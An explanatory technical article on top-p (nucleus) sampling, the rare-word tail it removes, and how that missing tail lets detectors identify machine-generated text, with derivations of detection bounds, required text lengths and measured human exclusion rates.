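# Top-p (nucleus) sampling, the missing tail of rare words, and the detection of machine-generated text

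## How a language model picks words, and what top-p sampling removes

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, is a way of choosing each word when a language model generates text. It ranks the possible next words by the probability the model gives them, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share *p*, and picks the next word at random from those, according to their probabilities. The remaining words cannot be picked at that point in the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (2019) because text drawn from all the words a model could pick tended to drift into nonsense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual values of *p*.

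People use words from the tail, the region that top-p sampling excludes, at a low but fairly steady rate. A long document without any of these words is therefore more likely to have been written by a machine than by a person. Machine text may also differ from human text in ways unrelated to top-p sampling, so evidence is needed to determine how much of its detectability comes from the missing tail.

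### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, the token's logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function named softmax. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the step as

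$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)},$$

where *z* with the subscript *v* is the logit of token *v* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Since the exponential of any number is positive, no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. An absurd continuation gets a very small one.

To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, has the model compute a new distribution for the longer text, and picks again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This basic procedure never revises an earlier choice, so a strange token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

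The model supplies only the probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks the words, and the same model can produce very different prose under different rules.

### Rules for picking a token

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Beam search instead tracks several partial continuations at once, extends each, and keeps the few with the highest overall probability. Both rules are meant to find the most probable text.

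Pure sampling draws each token at random from the whole next-token distribution, so a token with probability 0.02 comes up about twice in a hundred draws.

Before drawing a token, the software divides every logit by a number *t*, called the temperature, and then applies softmax. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, but every token stays possible at any positive temperature.

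Top-k sampling keeps the *k* likeliest tokens, discards the rest, and rescales what remains so that it sums to one. Top-p sampling also discards and rescales, but it fixes the probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. The nucleus is the smallest set of tokens *N* that satisfies

$$\sum_{x \in N} P(x \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p.$$

If *Z* is the probability that this set actually holds, the distribution from which the sampler draws is

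$$P'(x \mid \text{text so far}) = \begin{cases} P(x \mid \text{text so far})/Z & \text{if } x \in N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, call *Z* the retained mass. They prove that top-p sampling, with its rescaling, is equivalent to pure sampling that throws away any token drawn from outside the nucleus and draws again from inside. At any single step, top-p and pure sampling therefore differ only with probability 1 − *Z*. The difference is small for one token but adds up over many.

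### A worked example

Suppose only eight tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with the probabilities in the second column below. The last three columns show the probabilities after top-p sampling at 0.9, top-k sampling at 3, and a temperature of 0.5, each applied alone.

| Token | Probability | Running total | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Top-k, *k* = 3 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.457 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
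| floor | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.228 | 0.273 | 0.173 |
| sofa | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| bed | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.032 |
| table | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.014 |
| roof | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| moon | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| treaty | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The first four tokens have a total probability of 0.86, which is less than 0.9, so the sampler adds "table" and reaches 0.92. Dividing the five remaining probabilities by 0.92 gives the fourth column. "Roof", "moon" and "treaty" can no longer occur. Their combined probability was 0.08, a little less than the 0.1 that the setting suggests. Because the sampler can only include whole tokens, the nucleus usually holds somewhat more than *p* and the tail somewhat less than 1 − *p*. Many people would write about a cat on a roof, so the sampler has removed a plausible word along with an odd one like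 "treaty".

Suppose the text has reached "The cat sat on the sofa and licked its", and the model gives "paws" a probability of 0.93, "fur" 0.03, "leg" 0.02, and "lips" and "chin" 0.01 each. The nucleus at 0.9 shrinks from five tokens to one, so the sampler has to write "paws". Top-k sampling with *k* = 3 keeps three tokens in both contexts, covering 0.77 of the probability in the first and 0.98 here.

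Real distributions vary much more. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives examples from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The", the nucleus contains more than ten thousand words. After "My name", "is" has a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 allows only "is" and removes good continuations such as "was". A token can have a probability of almost 1 − *p* and still fall outside the nucleus. Whether a word is in the tail depends on its rank in that context, and the tail regularly includes common words.

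The order of temperature and truncation also matters. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5 to the cat example and then cuts at 0.9, the nucleus shrinks from five tokens to three. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, truncates first by default and applies the temperature afterwards. Two systems with the same *p* and temperature can therefore exclude different words.

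### Why developers began to cut off the tail

Truncation came into use for generating stories. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained models on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and drew each word from the 10 most likely. Beam search had produced short, generic text with phrases copied from the training data. Sampling from the full distribution let in very unlikely words, and the model could not continue well after one because its training had not included such mistakes.

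Holtzman and colleagues measured both faults. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 passages under each of many decoding settings. Each passage continued the opening paragraph (at most 40 tokens) of a web document that the model had not seen in training, and ran until the model ended the document or reached 200 tokens. When the prompt was a made-up news item about unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of one Mexican university, and pure sampling produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor named Chuperas Omwell.

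Their comparison with human text uses several statistics. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 12 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. The repetition rate is the share of passages that end in a loop, where a phrase of two or more tokens appears at least three times in a row. The word-frequency slope, or Zipf coefficient, describes how fast frequency falls from the most common words to the rarer ones, with higher values meaning a steeper fall. HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, and higher scores are better.

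| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetition (%) | Word-frequency slope | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28 | 0.93 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | 1.00 | – |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 1.48 | 28.94 | 0.94 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
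| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating itself in nearly three passages out of four. Holtzman and colleagues traced this to a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes the model assign a higher probability to repeating it again. Human writing seldom uses many high-probability tokens in a row. They conjecture that this is a property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way would still have the problem.

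Pure sampling matched the human word-frequency slope exactly and hardly ever looped, but its perplexity was almost twice that of human text. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came closest to human perplexity. It did not score best on every measure, and top-k sampling with *k* = 640 performed nearly as well, so the table is stronger evidence for cutting the tail at the right point than for top-p sampling in particular. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the tail because it is an average, and text can match the human figure without containing any words from outside the nucleus.

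The HUSE column reports scores from a measure that is itself a kind of detector. For each decoding method, 20 annotators rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then tried to separate human from machine passages using only that rating and the passage's probability under the model. A high score means the classifier failed. When Holtzman and colleagues first applied this to ordinary top-k and top-p text, the scores were near 0, although people preferred that text. They attributed this to truncation, which gives most of the vocabulary a probability of zero. To get usable scores, they generated new passages from a mixture with one tenth of the weight on the full distribution. The 0.97 for top-p sampling therefore describes text in which tail words still occurred, at roughly a tenth of their normal rate, and not top-p text as people actually use it.

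The tail does so much damage because it contains so many words, even though each is very improbable. Holtzman and colleagues call it unreliable because it consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are "over-represented in the aggregate". One bad token with a probability of 0.00001 hardly matters, but thousands of them may have a combined probability of several hundredths. At 0.05 per step, a passage of 200 tokens would contain about ten draws from the tail, each of which affects the words that follow.

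Hewitt and colleagues attribute the excess to how models are trained. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it is safer for the model to give every word a little probability. They therefore treat the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the nearly uniform part. They illustrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences. When this model was mixed with a uniform distribution, its output turned to gibberish as soon as it drew one word that the counts did not support.

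Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, add a structural cause of errors in a model's probabilities, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers that summarizes the context, so it cannot represent every possible distribution, and some of its probabilities have to be wrong. The paper proves that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than *δ*, it cannot overestimate any probability by more than 1 − exp(−*δ*). A sampler that drops all tokens below that threshold will therefore drop every token that could never occur. For *δ* = 0.05 the threshold is about 0.049, which would remove nearly all tokens in most contexts. Finlayson and colleagues note that a threshold also discards some tokens that people do use.

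Cutting the tail by rank removes the model's errors, but it also removes the rarer words that human writers choose. This is the weakness of truncation and the reason it matters for detection. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people use each token, human writers should choose tail words as often as the tail's probability implies. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) found in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* that Meta's OPT models were not calibrated in this sense and put too much probability on the words they ranked as most likely.

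Truncation is now used well beyond GPT-2. Khanbayov and Kurban count roughly a dozen rules, including min-p, which keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Nearly all of these rules keep the highest-ranked tokens and drop the rest. The original reason for truncating may be weaker now. La Rosa tested thirteen open models, trained to follow instructions, on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions under plain sampling, mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. Truncation recovered most of the loss. On the models that held their accuracy, no truncation rule beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, and default temperatures are usually between 0.6 and 1.0. These tasks have one correct answer,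 so the result may not carry over to essays or stories, which depend much more on word choice.

### How researchers measure detection

In detection research, the generator is the model that wrote a text, and the detector is the method that decides whether a machine wrote it. Most detectors output a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written.

Accuracy is the share of texts that the detector labels correctly. Experimenters usually test on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can mislead outside the laboratory. If 95 of every 100 essays are human-written, a detector that labels every essay human is 95% accurate even though it catches no machine-written essays.

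The other common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of machine texts caught) against the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) as the threshold moves. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on a recent detector, describes AUROC in the usual way, as the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a school or a court would need, so some researchers also report the share of machine texts caught when only 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged.

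In white-box detection the detector has the generator's own probabilities, while in black-box detection it has only the text and must either work without probabilities or use another model's. The missing tail is easiest to test for in the white-box case, because someone who has the model, the prompt and the sampling settings can rebuild the nucleus at every position and look for tokens outside it. Unless someone has edited the text, a single token outside the nucleus shows that the model did not generate the text at those settings. If there are no such tokens, the text is more likely to be machine-generated, and this evidence gets stronger as the text gets longer.

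A trained classifier is fitted to texts labelled "human" or "machine", and it can pick up any regularity that separates the two sets, whether or not it is related to sampling. A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples. It computes its score from a language model's probabilities, based on, for example, how likely the tokens are on average or how high they rank. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) compares both kinds of detector on the usual type of test, with 500 human paragraphs from each collection of texts and an equal number of machine paragraphs, which a model wrote by continuing the first 120 tokens of the human ones.

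## Why the difference grows with document length

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) connected the missing tail to document length in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which studied how to detect news articles written by their model Grover. If each token of a human-written article falls inside the nucleus with probability *p*, all *n* tokens fall inside with probability $p^n$, which approaches zero as *n* grows. In an article generated by top-p sampling, every token falls inside the nucleus, whatever the article's length.

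The table gives $p^n$, the expected share of human texts with no token from the tail.

| Length in tokens | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.96 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.072 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.017 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00028 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0066 |

Twenty-five tokens make about one long sentence, and 500 tokens make a little under 400 English words. Zellers and colleagues set *p* to 0.96 for the articles they showed to human raters. At that setting, the share of human texts with no tail tokens drops below 5% after 74 tokens, compared with 29 tokens at 0.9 and 299 at 0.99. This share depends mainly on the expected number of tail tokens, $n(1-p)$, because $p^n$ is close to $e^{-n(1-p)}$. A human text of 100 tokens at 0.96 and one of 400 tokens at 0.99 should each contain about four tail tokens, and each has a slightly under 2% chance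 of containing none.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a detector has the generator, the prompt and the value of *p*. Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated, which makes human text statistically the same as pure sampling from it. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a human writes the text *x*, *M*(*x*) the probability that the generator writes it, and $Z_t$ the mass of the nucleus at token *t*. Because top-p sampling rescales by $1/Z_t$ at each token, the ratio of the two probabilities is

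$$\frac{M(x)}{H(x)} = \begin{cases} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \dfrac{1}{Z_t} & \text{if every token of } x \text{ is inside its nucleus} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One token outside the nucleus makes the ratio zero and rules out the generator. Each token inside the nucleus multiplies the ratio by slightly more than 1, for example about 1.04 when $Z_t$ is 0.96. After 100 such tokens the text is about 59 times as probable under the generator as under a human writer, and after 200 tokens about 3,500 times. The evidence for a machine never becomes conclusive, because a person might also write any text the generator can produce. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on detection, that certainty about a machine source would require a text no human could have written.

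The conclusion to draw from a ratio of 59 depends on how common machine text is. If 1% of a set of essays came from the generator, a 100-token essay with no tokens outside the nucleus would have a 37% chance of being one of them. For a 200-token essay, the chance would be 97%.

When human and machine texts are equally common, the best rule is to pick the source that gives the text the higher probability. *M*(*x*) is at least *H*(*x*) whenever all tokens are inside, so the rule is to pick "machine" if there are no outside tokens and "human" if there are any. The error rate of this rule depends on the total variation distance between the two sources, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*). The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no text in common. Schnell gives the standard result that no detector can have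 an average error below (1 − distance)/2.

The distance also equals the sum of *M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) over only those texts that the generator is more likely to write. Up to ties, those are the texts that stay inside the nucleus throughout. The generator's probabilities for them add up to 1. The human probabilities add up to *q*, the chance that a human text stays inside. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(M, H) = 1 - q, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

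If every nucleus holds exactly *p* of the probability, then *q* is $p^n$ for a document of *n* tokens. At *p* = 0.96, the best possible detection accuracy is 82% for 25 tokens and 99.2% for 100. At *p* = 0.99, it is 61% for 25 tokens, 82% for 100 and 99.7% for 500.

The rule never misses a machine text, so all its errors are human texts that happened to stay inside the nucleus. This is a problem for a school, which would rather miss some machine essays than wrongly accuse a student. If every nucleus holds the same total probability, all texts of the same length with no token outside the nucleus are equally suspicious, and the detector can reduce false alarms only by leaving some of them unflagged at random. If it may flag at most 1% of human texts at *p* = 0.96, it can catch about 3% of machine texts of 25 tokens and 59% of those of 100 tokens. From 113 tokens on, it can catch them all.

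A better model does not remove this difference. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argues that detection will get harder as models improve, because the total variation distance between human and machine text limits the AUROC of every detector. In one of its experiments, which used small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. The paper's argument applies to a generator that samples from its whole distribution. A perfect model would have a distance of 0 under pure sampling and be undetectable, but under top-p sampling its distance from human text would still be 1 − *q*, which approaches 1 as the document gets longer.

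### What happens when the assumptions fail

The exact value of *q* is the product of all the $Z_t$ in a text, averaged over the texts that the generator writes. Each $Z_t$ is at least *p* and usually a little more, so $p^n$ is a lower bound on *q*, and human texts stay inside the nucleus somewhat more often than the table suggests. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that, across five open models, the nucleus held 0.92 of the probability on average at *p* = 0.9 and 0.96 at *p* = 0.95. The table's 0.96 column is therefore a fair guide to text generated at *p* = 0.95. For 100 tokens it gives 0.017, almost three times the 0.006 from $0.95^{100}$.

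The mass of the nucleus also varies from token to token. Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026), in *DMAP*, explain that it is only just above *p* at most positions but close to 1 at some, where one continuation is nearly certain. A nucleus with a mass of 0.999 supplies almost no evidence, since a human writer would hardly ever choose a token outside it. Extra length therefore helps only if it adds positions where the writer had a real choice, and a page of standard contract language may provide less evidence than a paragraph of fiction. Schnell notes that, in general, extra text can never hurt the best possible detector but need not bring its error down to zero. For the missing tail, the error goes to zero if the total mass outside the nucleus grows without limit as the text gets longer.

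Calibration matters less than the derivation may suggest. Let *q* be the share of real human texts that stay inside the nucleus. Since all generated texts stay inside it, the total variation distance is at least 1 − *q*, whatever the human distribution is, and looking for outside tokens still gives an accuracy of 1 − *q*/2. Miscalibration changes *q*. If the tail held 4% of the model's probability but people used it for only 3% of their tokens, 4.8% of human texts of 100 tokens would stay inside, instead of 1.7%. The actual share has to be measured.

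When the model is miscalibrated, the test is no longer the best one available. Human and machine texts then also differ in which tokens they use inside the nucleus. A detector can use these differences too, and they can also grow with length. Zellers and colleagues found that pure samples from Grover became more surprising to Grover, relative to human articles, the further into the article they looked. Truncation cannot be the cause, because pure sampling has no missing tail. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that the logarithm of the perplexity of a long machine text, measured by the model that wrote it, converges to the average entropy (expected surprise) of the model's next-token distributions. Long texts that do not fit this pattern stand out, whether or not the sampler truncated. A detector's improvement with length is therefore only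 weak evidence that it relies on the missing tail.

The formula $p^n$ also treats tokens as independent, and this follows from perfect calibration. Kempton and colleagues arrange the possible next tokens from most to least likely along a segment from 0 to 1, give each token a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point within the stretch of the token that occurred. They prove that for pure sampling these points are independent and spread evenly over the segment, whatever the text is about. The proof works because the model's probabilities already take all the preceding text into account.

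Rare words cluster in human texts instead of appearing independently of one another. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports the linguist Kenneth Church's finding that a topical word with probability *P* of appearing in a text has a probability of about *P*/2 of appearing twice, far more than the $P^2$ that independence would imply. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) found that clustering is generally stronger for rarer words. In *Beyond word frequency* (2009), a word's semantic class predicted clustering better than its frequency did, accounting for 32% of the variance against 26%.

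These studies count words across whole texts, and a language model corrects for part of the effect. Once an unusual surname has appeared, the model gives it a higher probability, and its second use may well be inside the nucleus. The model cannot fully correct for differences between writers. Suppose half of all writers choose a token outside the nucleus 1% of the time and the other half 7% of the time. The average is 4%, but 18% of 100-token texts would contain no token outside the nucleus, eleven times the share if every writer had a rate of 4%. Nearly all of those texts would come from the more predictable half. Variation of this kind always raises *q*, and false accusations fall mostly on people who write plainly. Garcés Arias and colleagues also warn for this reason that a rate per token does not determine what happens in a whole passage.

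The model, the prompt or *p* may not be available to the detector. Zellers and colleagues stress that the generator's own probabilities define the nucleus, so a detector with a different model of language will have more trouble locating the empty tail. A token inside the generator's nucleus may be outside the one the detector reconstructs. A missing prompt has a similar effect, mainly at the start of a text. Kempton and colleagues found that leaving out the prompt made their patterns only slightly noisier for texts of 300 tokens, without changing their shape, but made a clear difference for texts of 50 tokens.

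Editing is harder to handle, because a person who changes one word can put a tail token into any machine text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies a generator whose next token is replaced, with some fixed probability, by a token from any other source. The paper finds the exact replacement rate needed to make up for the largest gap between the machine's probabilities and those of some human writer. At or above that rate, no detector can work at any length, while below it, errors vanish as the text grows. The theorem assumes that every token possible for one source is possible for the other, which truncation violates, but a direct calculation gives the corresponding limit for top-p text. If the tail holds 4% of the probability at every step, replacing 4% of tokens with draws from the tail restores the model's full distribution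 exactly. If the model is calibrated, the result is indistinguishable from human text. This assumes that the replacements are made during generation, so that later words follow from them. Someone who edits a finished text may leave other traces.

### Counting the tokens outside the nucleus

Once machine texts can contain outside tokens, a detector has to count them and test whether there are too few for a human writer. Suppose human texts have an outside token at 4% of positions and machine texts, because of edits or an imperfectly reconstructed nucleus, at 1%. If positions are independent, each inside token adds log(0.99/0.96), or 0.031, to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of a machine, and each outside token subtracts log 4, or 1.39. It takes about 45 inside tokens to offset one outside token, whereas under the original rule no number would have been enough.

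Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the length that such a test needs. It applies to any detector that averages a score over tokens:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}\right)^2.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token score in human text, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those in machine text. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 2.33 allows 1% false positives, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives 80% detection of machine texts. $\rho$ corrects for dependence between tokens. It is 1 for independent tokens and smaller when neighboring tokens carry overlapping information. Janga and Zhan simulated moderately dependent scores with a $\rho$ of 0.54. The formula gave 298 tokens, and 300 was the shortest length they tested that reached 80% detection.

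The formula applies to the missing tail if each token scores 1 when it is inside the nucleus and 0 when it is outside. If *h* is the rate of outside tokens in human text and *m* the rate in machine text, the difference between the means is *h* − *m* and the standard deviations are $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$ and $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The table shows the approximate lengths needed to catch 80% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones.

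| Outside tokens, human text | Outside tokens, machine text | Length needed, independent tokens | Length needed, *ρ* = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 100 | 190 |
| 8% | 4% | 400 | 730 |
| 4% | 1% | 320 | 600 |
| 4% | 2% | 820 | 1,500 |
| 4% | 3% | 3,600 | 6,700 |

The formula treats the average score as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when the expected counts are small. An exact calculation for independent tokens gives 81 tokens for the first row and 287 for the third. If machine text contained no tokens from outside the nucleus, 56 tokens would be enough at a human rate of 8%, and 113 at 4%. So a 1% error rate in reconstructing the nucleus, or a light edit, more than doubles the number of tokens needed in the 4% case. If the human and machine rates are close, the test needs several thousand tokens.

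Li and colleagues apply the same principle to existing detectors, many of which average a score over tokens, so a few extreme values can distort the result. They limit how strongly any one token can count against a machine source. When they replaced 20% of each machine passage with human text, the limit raised the detection rate of all seven detectors they tried, at a target of 5% false positives. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two models, gained 27 percentage points when the replacements were scattered at random. However, the limit also weakens genuine evidence that a person wrote the text.

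The threshold has to depend on length. At *p* = 0.96, it is not unusual for a human text of 25 tokens to stay entirely inside the nucleus, but it is extremely unlikely for one of 500 tokens. Janga and Zhan show that if human scores have the same average at every length, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag about 12% at 50 tokens. In their tests on real detectors, a Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% at 10 tokens. The same procedure flagged only 1% for a detector based on average log-probability, because human scores on that detector fall in very short texts. However, that detector missed machine texts.

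### Published results on how much text detection needs

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treated detection as a statistical test between two sources. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of machine texts that the best test misses shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where *n* is the number of tokens and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of human text from the generator, the average log ratio of a token's human probability to its machine probability. They derive this for independent tokens and extend it to sources whose long-run statistics are stable. They also show that *D* equals the model's average surprise at human text minus the entropy of human language, so a model with lower perplexity is harder to detect.

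Truncated text is an extreme case of their formula. The generator gives zero probability to tokens that people do use, which makes *D* infinite. The share of missed texts does reach zero once *q* is below the permitted false alarm rate, because a detector can then flag every text without an outside token and miss no machine text. With the two sources exchanged, the formula describes how fast the share of human texts mistaken for machine text falls with length. The divergence is then −log *Z*, or 0.041 per token at a mass of 0.96, and the share falls as $Z^n$. Zellers and colleagues made the same calculation with *p* in place of the actual mass of the nucleus.

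Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered the pessimistic reading of the total variation bound. Two sources may be hard to tell apart from one sample, but the distance between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. If the distance for one sample is *δ*, their theorem says that the best detector needs on the order of

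$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

samples to reach an AUROC of *A*. A sample here is a sentence or a passage. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) objects that the theorem presupposes known distributions and several independent samples, while a teacher usually has one essay by one student.

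Detecting text with a missing tail takes fewer tokens than the formula gives, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as a requirement. If each token is a sample and the nucleus holds 0.96 at every step, *δ* is 0.04 and the formula gives about 2,900 tokens for an AUROC of 0.99, before a constant that the theorem leaves open. The test for outside tokens needs only 96, because its AUROC is 1 − $Z^n$/2. The formula fits two sources that use the same tokens at slightly different rates, where chance variation can hide the difference. When the tail is completely empty, the machine side has no such variation, so the length needed grows only in proportion to 1/*δ*. Once machine texts contain some outside tokens, the squared term applies again. In the table of counts, reducing the gap between the rates from two percentage points to one raises the length from 820 tokens to 3,600.

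Detection needs even more text when sentences depend on one another or when parts of the machine text read like human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to documents made up of several topics, with dependent sentences within each topic, and the number of samples needed rises with the strength of that dependence. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) considers machine texts in which some spans read exactly like human writing, and finds that detection needs the fewest sentences when there are no such spans. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) bounds the detection error by counting how many passages fall into a set that the machine favors, much as the tail test counts tokens. If a share *a* of the machine text is human-like, the bound shrinks with length at a rate proportional to $(1-a)^2$,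 so when half the text is human-like, reaching the same bound takes four times as much text.

Detectors that do not test for the tail directly may need far more text than these calculations suggest. Janga and Zhan scored texts by their average log-probability under GPT-2. The machine texts came from two models trained to follow instructions, some using top-p sampling at 0.95 and others using greedy decoding. They estimated from the scores at 200 tokens that this detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of the machine texts at a 5% false positive rate.

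## How often human writers use words outside the nucleus

The chance that a human text stays inside the nucleus depends on how often people choose tokens outside it, which has to be measured on real text. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured it on 5,261 human-written passages of up to 256 tokens, taken from BookCorpus (fiction), WikiNews (news reports) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They ran the passages through five open models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and versions of Qwen 2, Mistral, Llama 3 and Falcon 2 (7 to 11 billion). At each position they checked whether a truncation setting would have allowed the writer's token. The exclusion rate is the share of tokens it would not have allowed.

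| Setting | Fiction (%) | News (%) | Wikipedia (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Top-k, *k* = 100 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

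At *p* = 0.95, people chose a token outside the nucleus about once in every 26 tokens, or just under 4% of the time (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 4.6%). For *p* = 0.9, the revised paper gives 8.0% in this experiment but 8.8% and 9.2% in two others, so a difference of one percentage point between settings or collections means little.

Most human choices are easy to predict. Half of the tokens were the model's most likely candidate, and 73% to 78%, depending on the collection, were among its top five. However, 4% to 7% ranked below the hundredth place. These unlikely words raise the average rank to about 50 for news and 155 for Wikipedia, although the median is below 2 in all three collections. GLTR, a 2019 tool that colors each word by its rank, relies on the same kind of count. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a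 similar difference for fiction, with human continuations containing more tokens outside a model's top 20 than model-written ones.

Top-k sampling excludes the most words from Wikipedia, where specialist terms often rank low in the model's predictions. Top-p sampling excludes the most from news, the most predictable of the three collections. A likely reason is that the nucleus can shrink to a single token when the model gives that token a very high probability, as Hewitt and colleagues illustrated with "My name".

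### Which words truncation removes

Garcés Arias and colleagues also counted the excluded words by part of speech. They took 200 passages from each collection, labeled the words with an automatic tagger, and ran three sizes of GPT-2 with *k* = 10. Top-k sampling excluded content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers) about 3.5 times as often as function words such as "the", "of" and "and".

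Exclusion rates were highest for adverbs (55%), verbs (53%) and adjectives (52%). Among function words they ranged from 7% for particles to 26% for conjunctions such as "because". Nouns and proper names were both at 35%, which is low for content words. The study counts tokens, and a long name usually takes several, the later of which are probably easy to predict once the name has begun. Small models may explain why these rates are so much higher than the 18% average for the five models at the same setting. In news, the exclusion rate for content words fell from 40.5% with the smallest of the three GPT-2 models to 32.5% with the largest.

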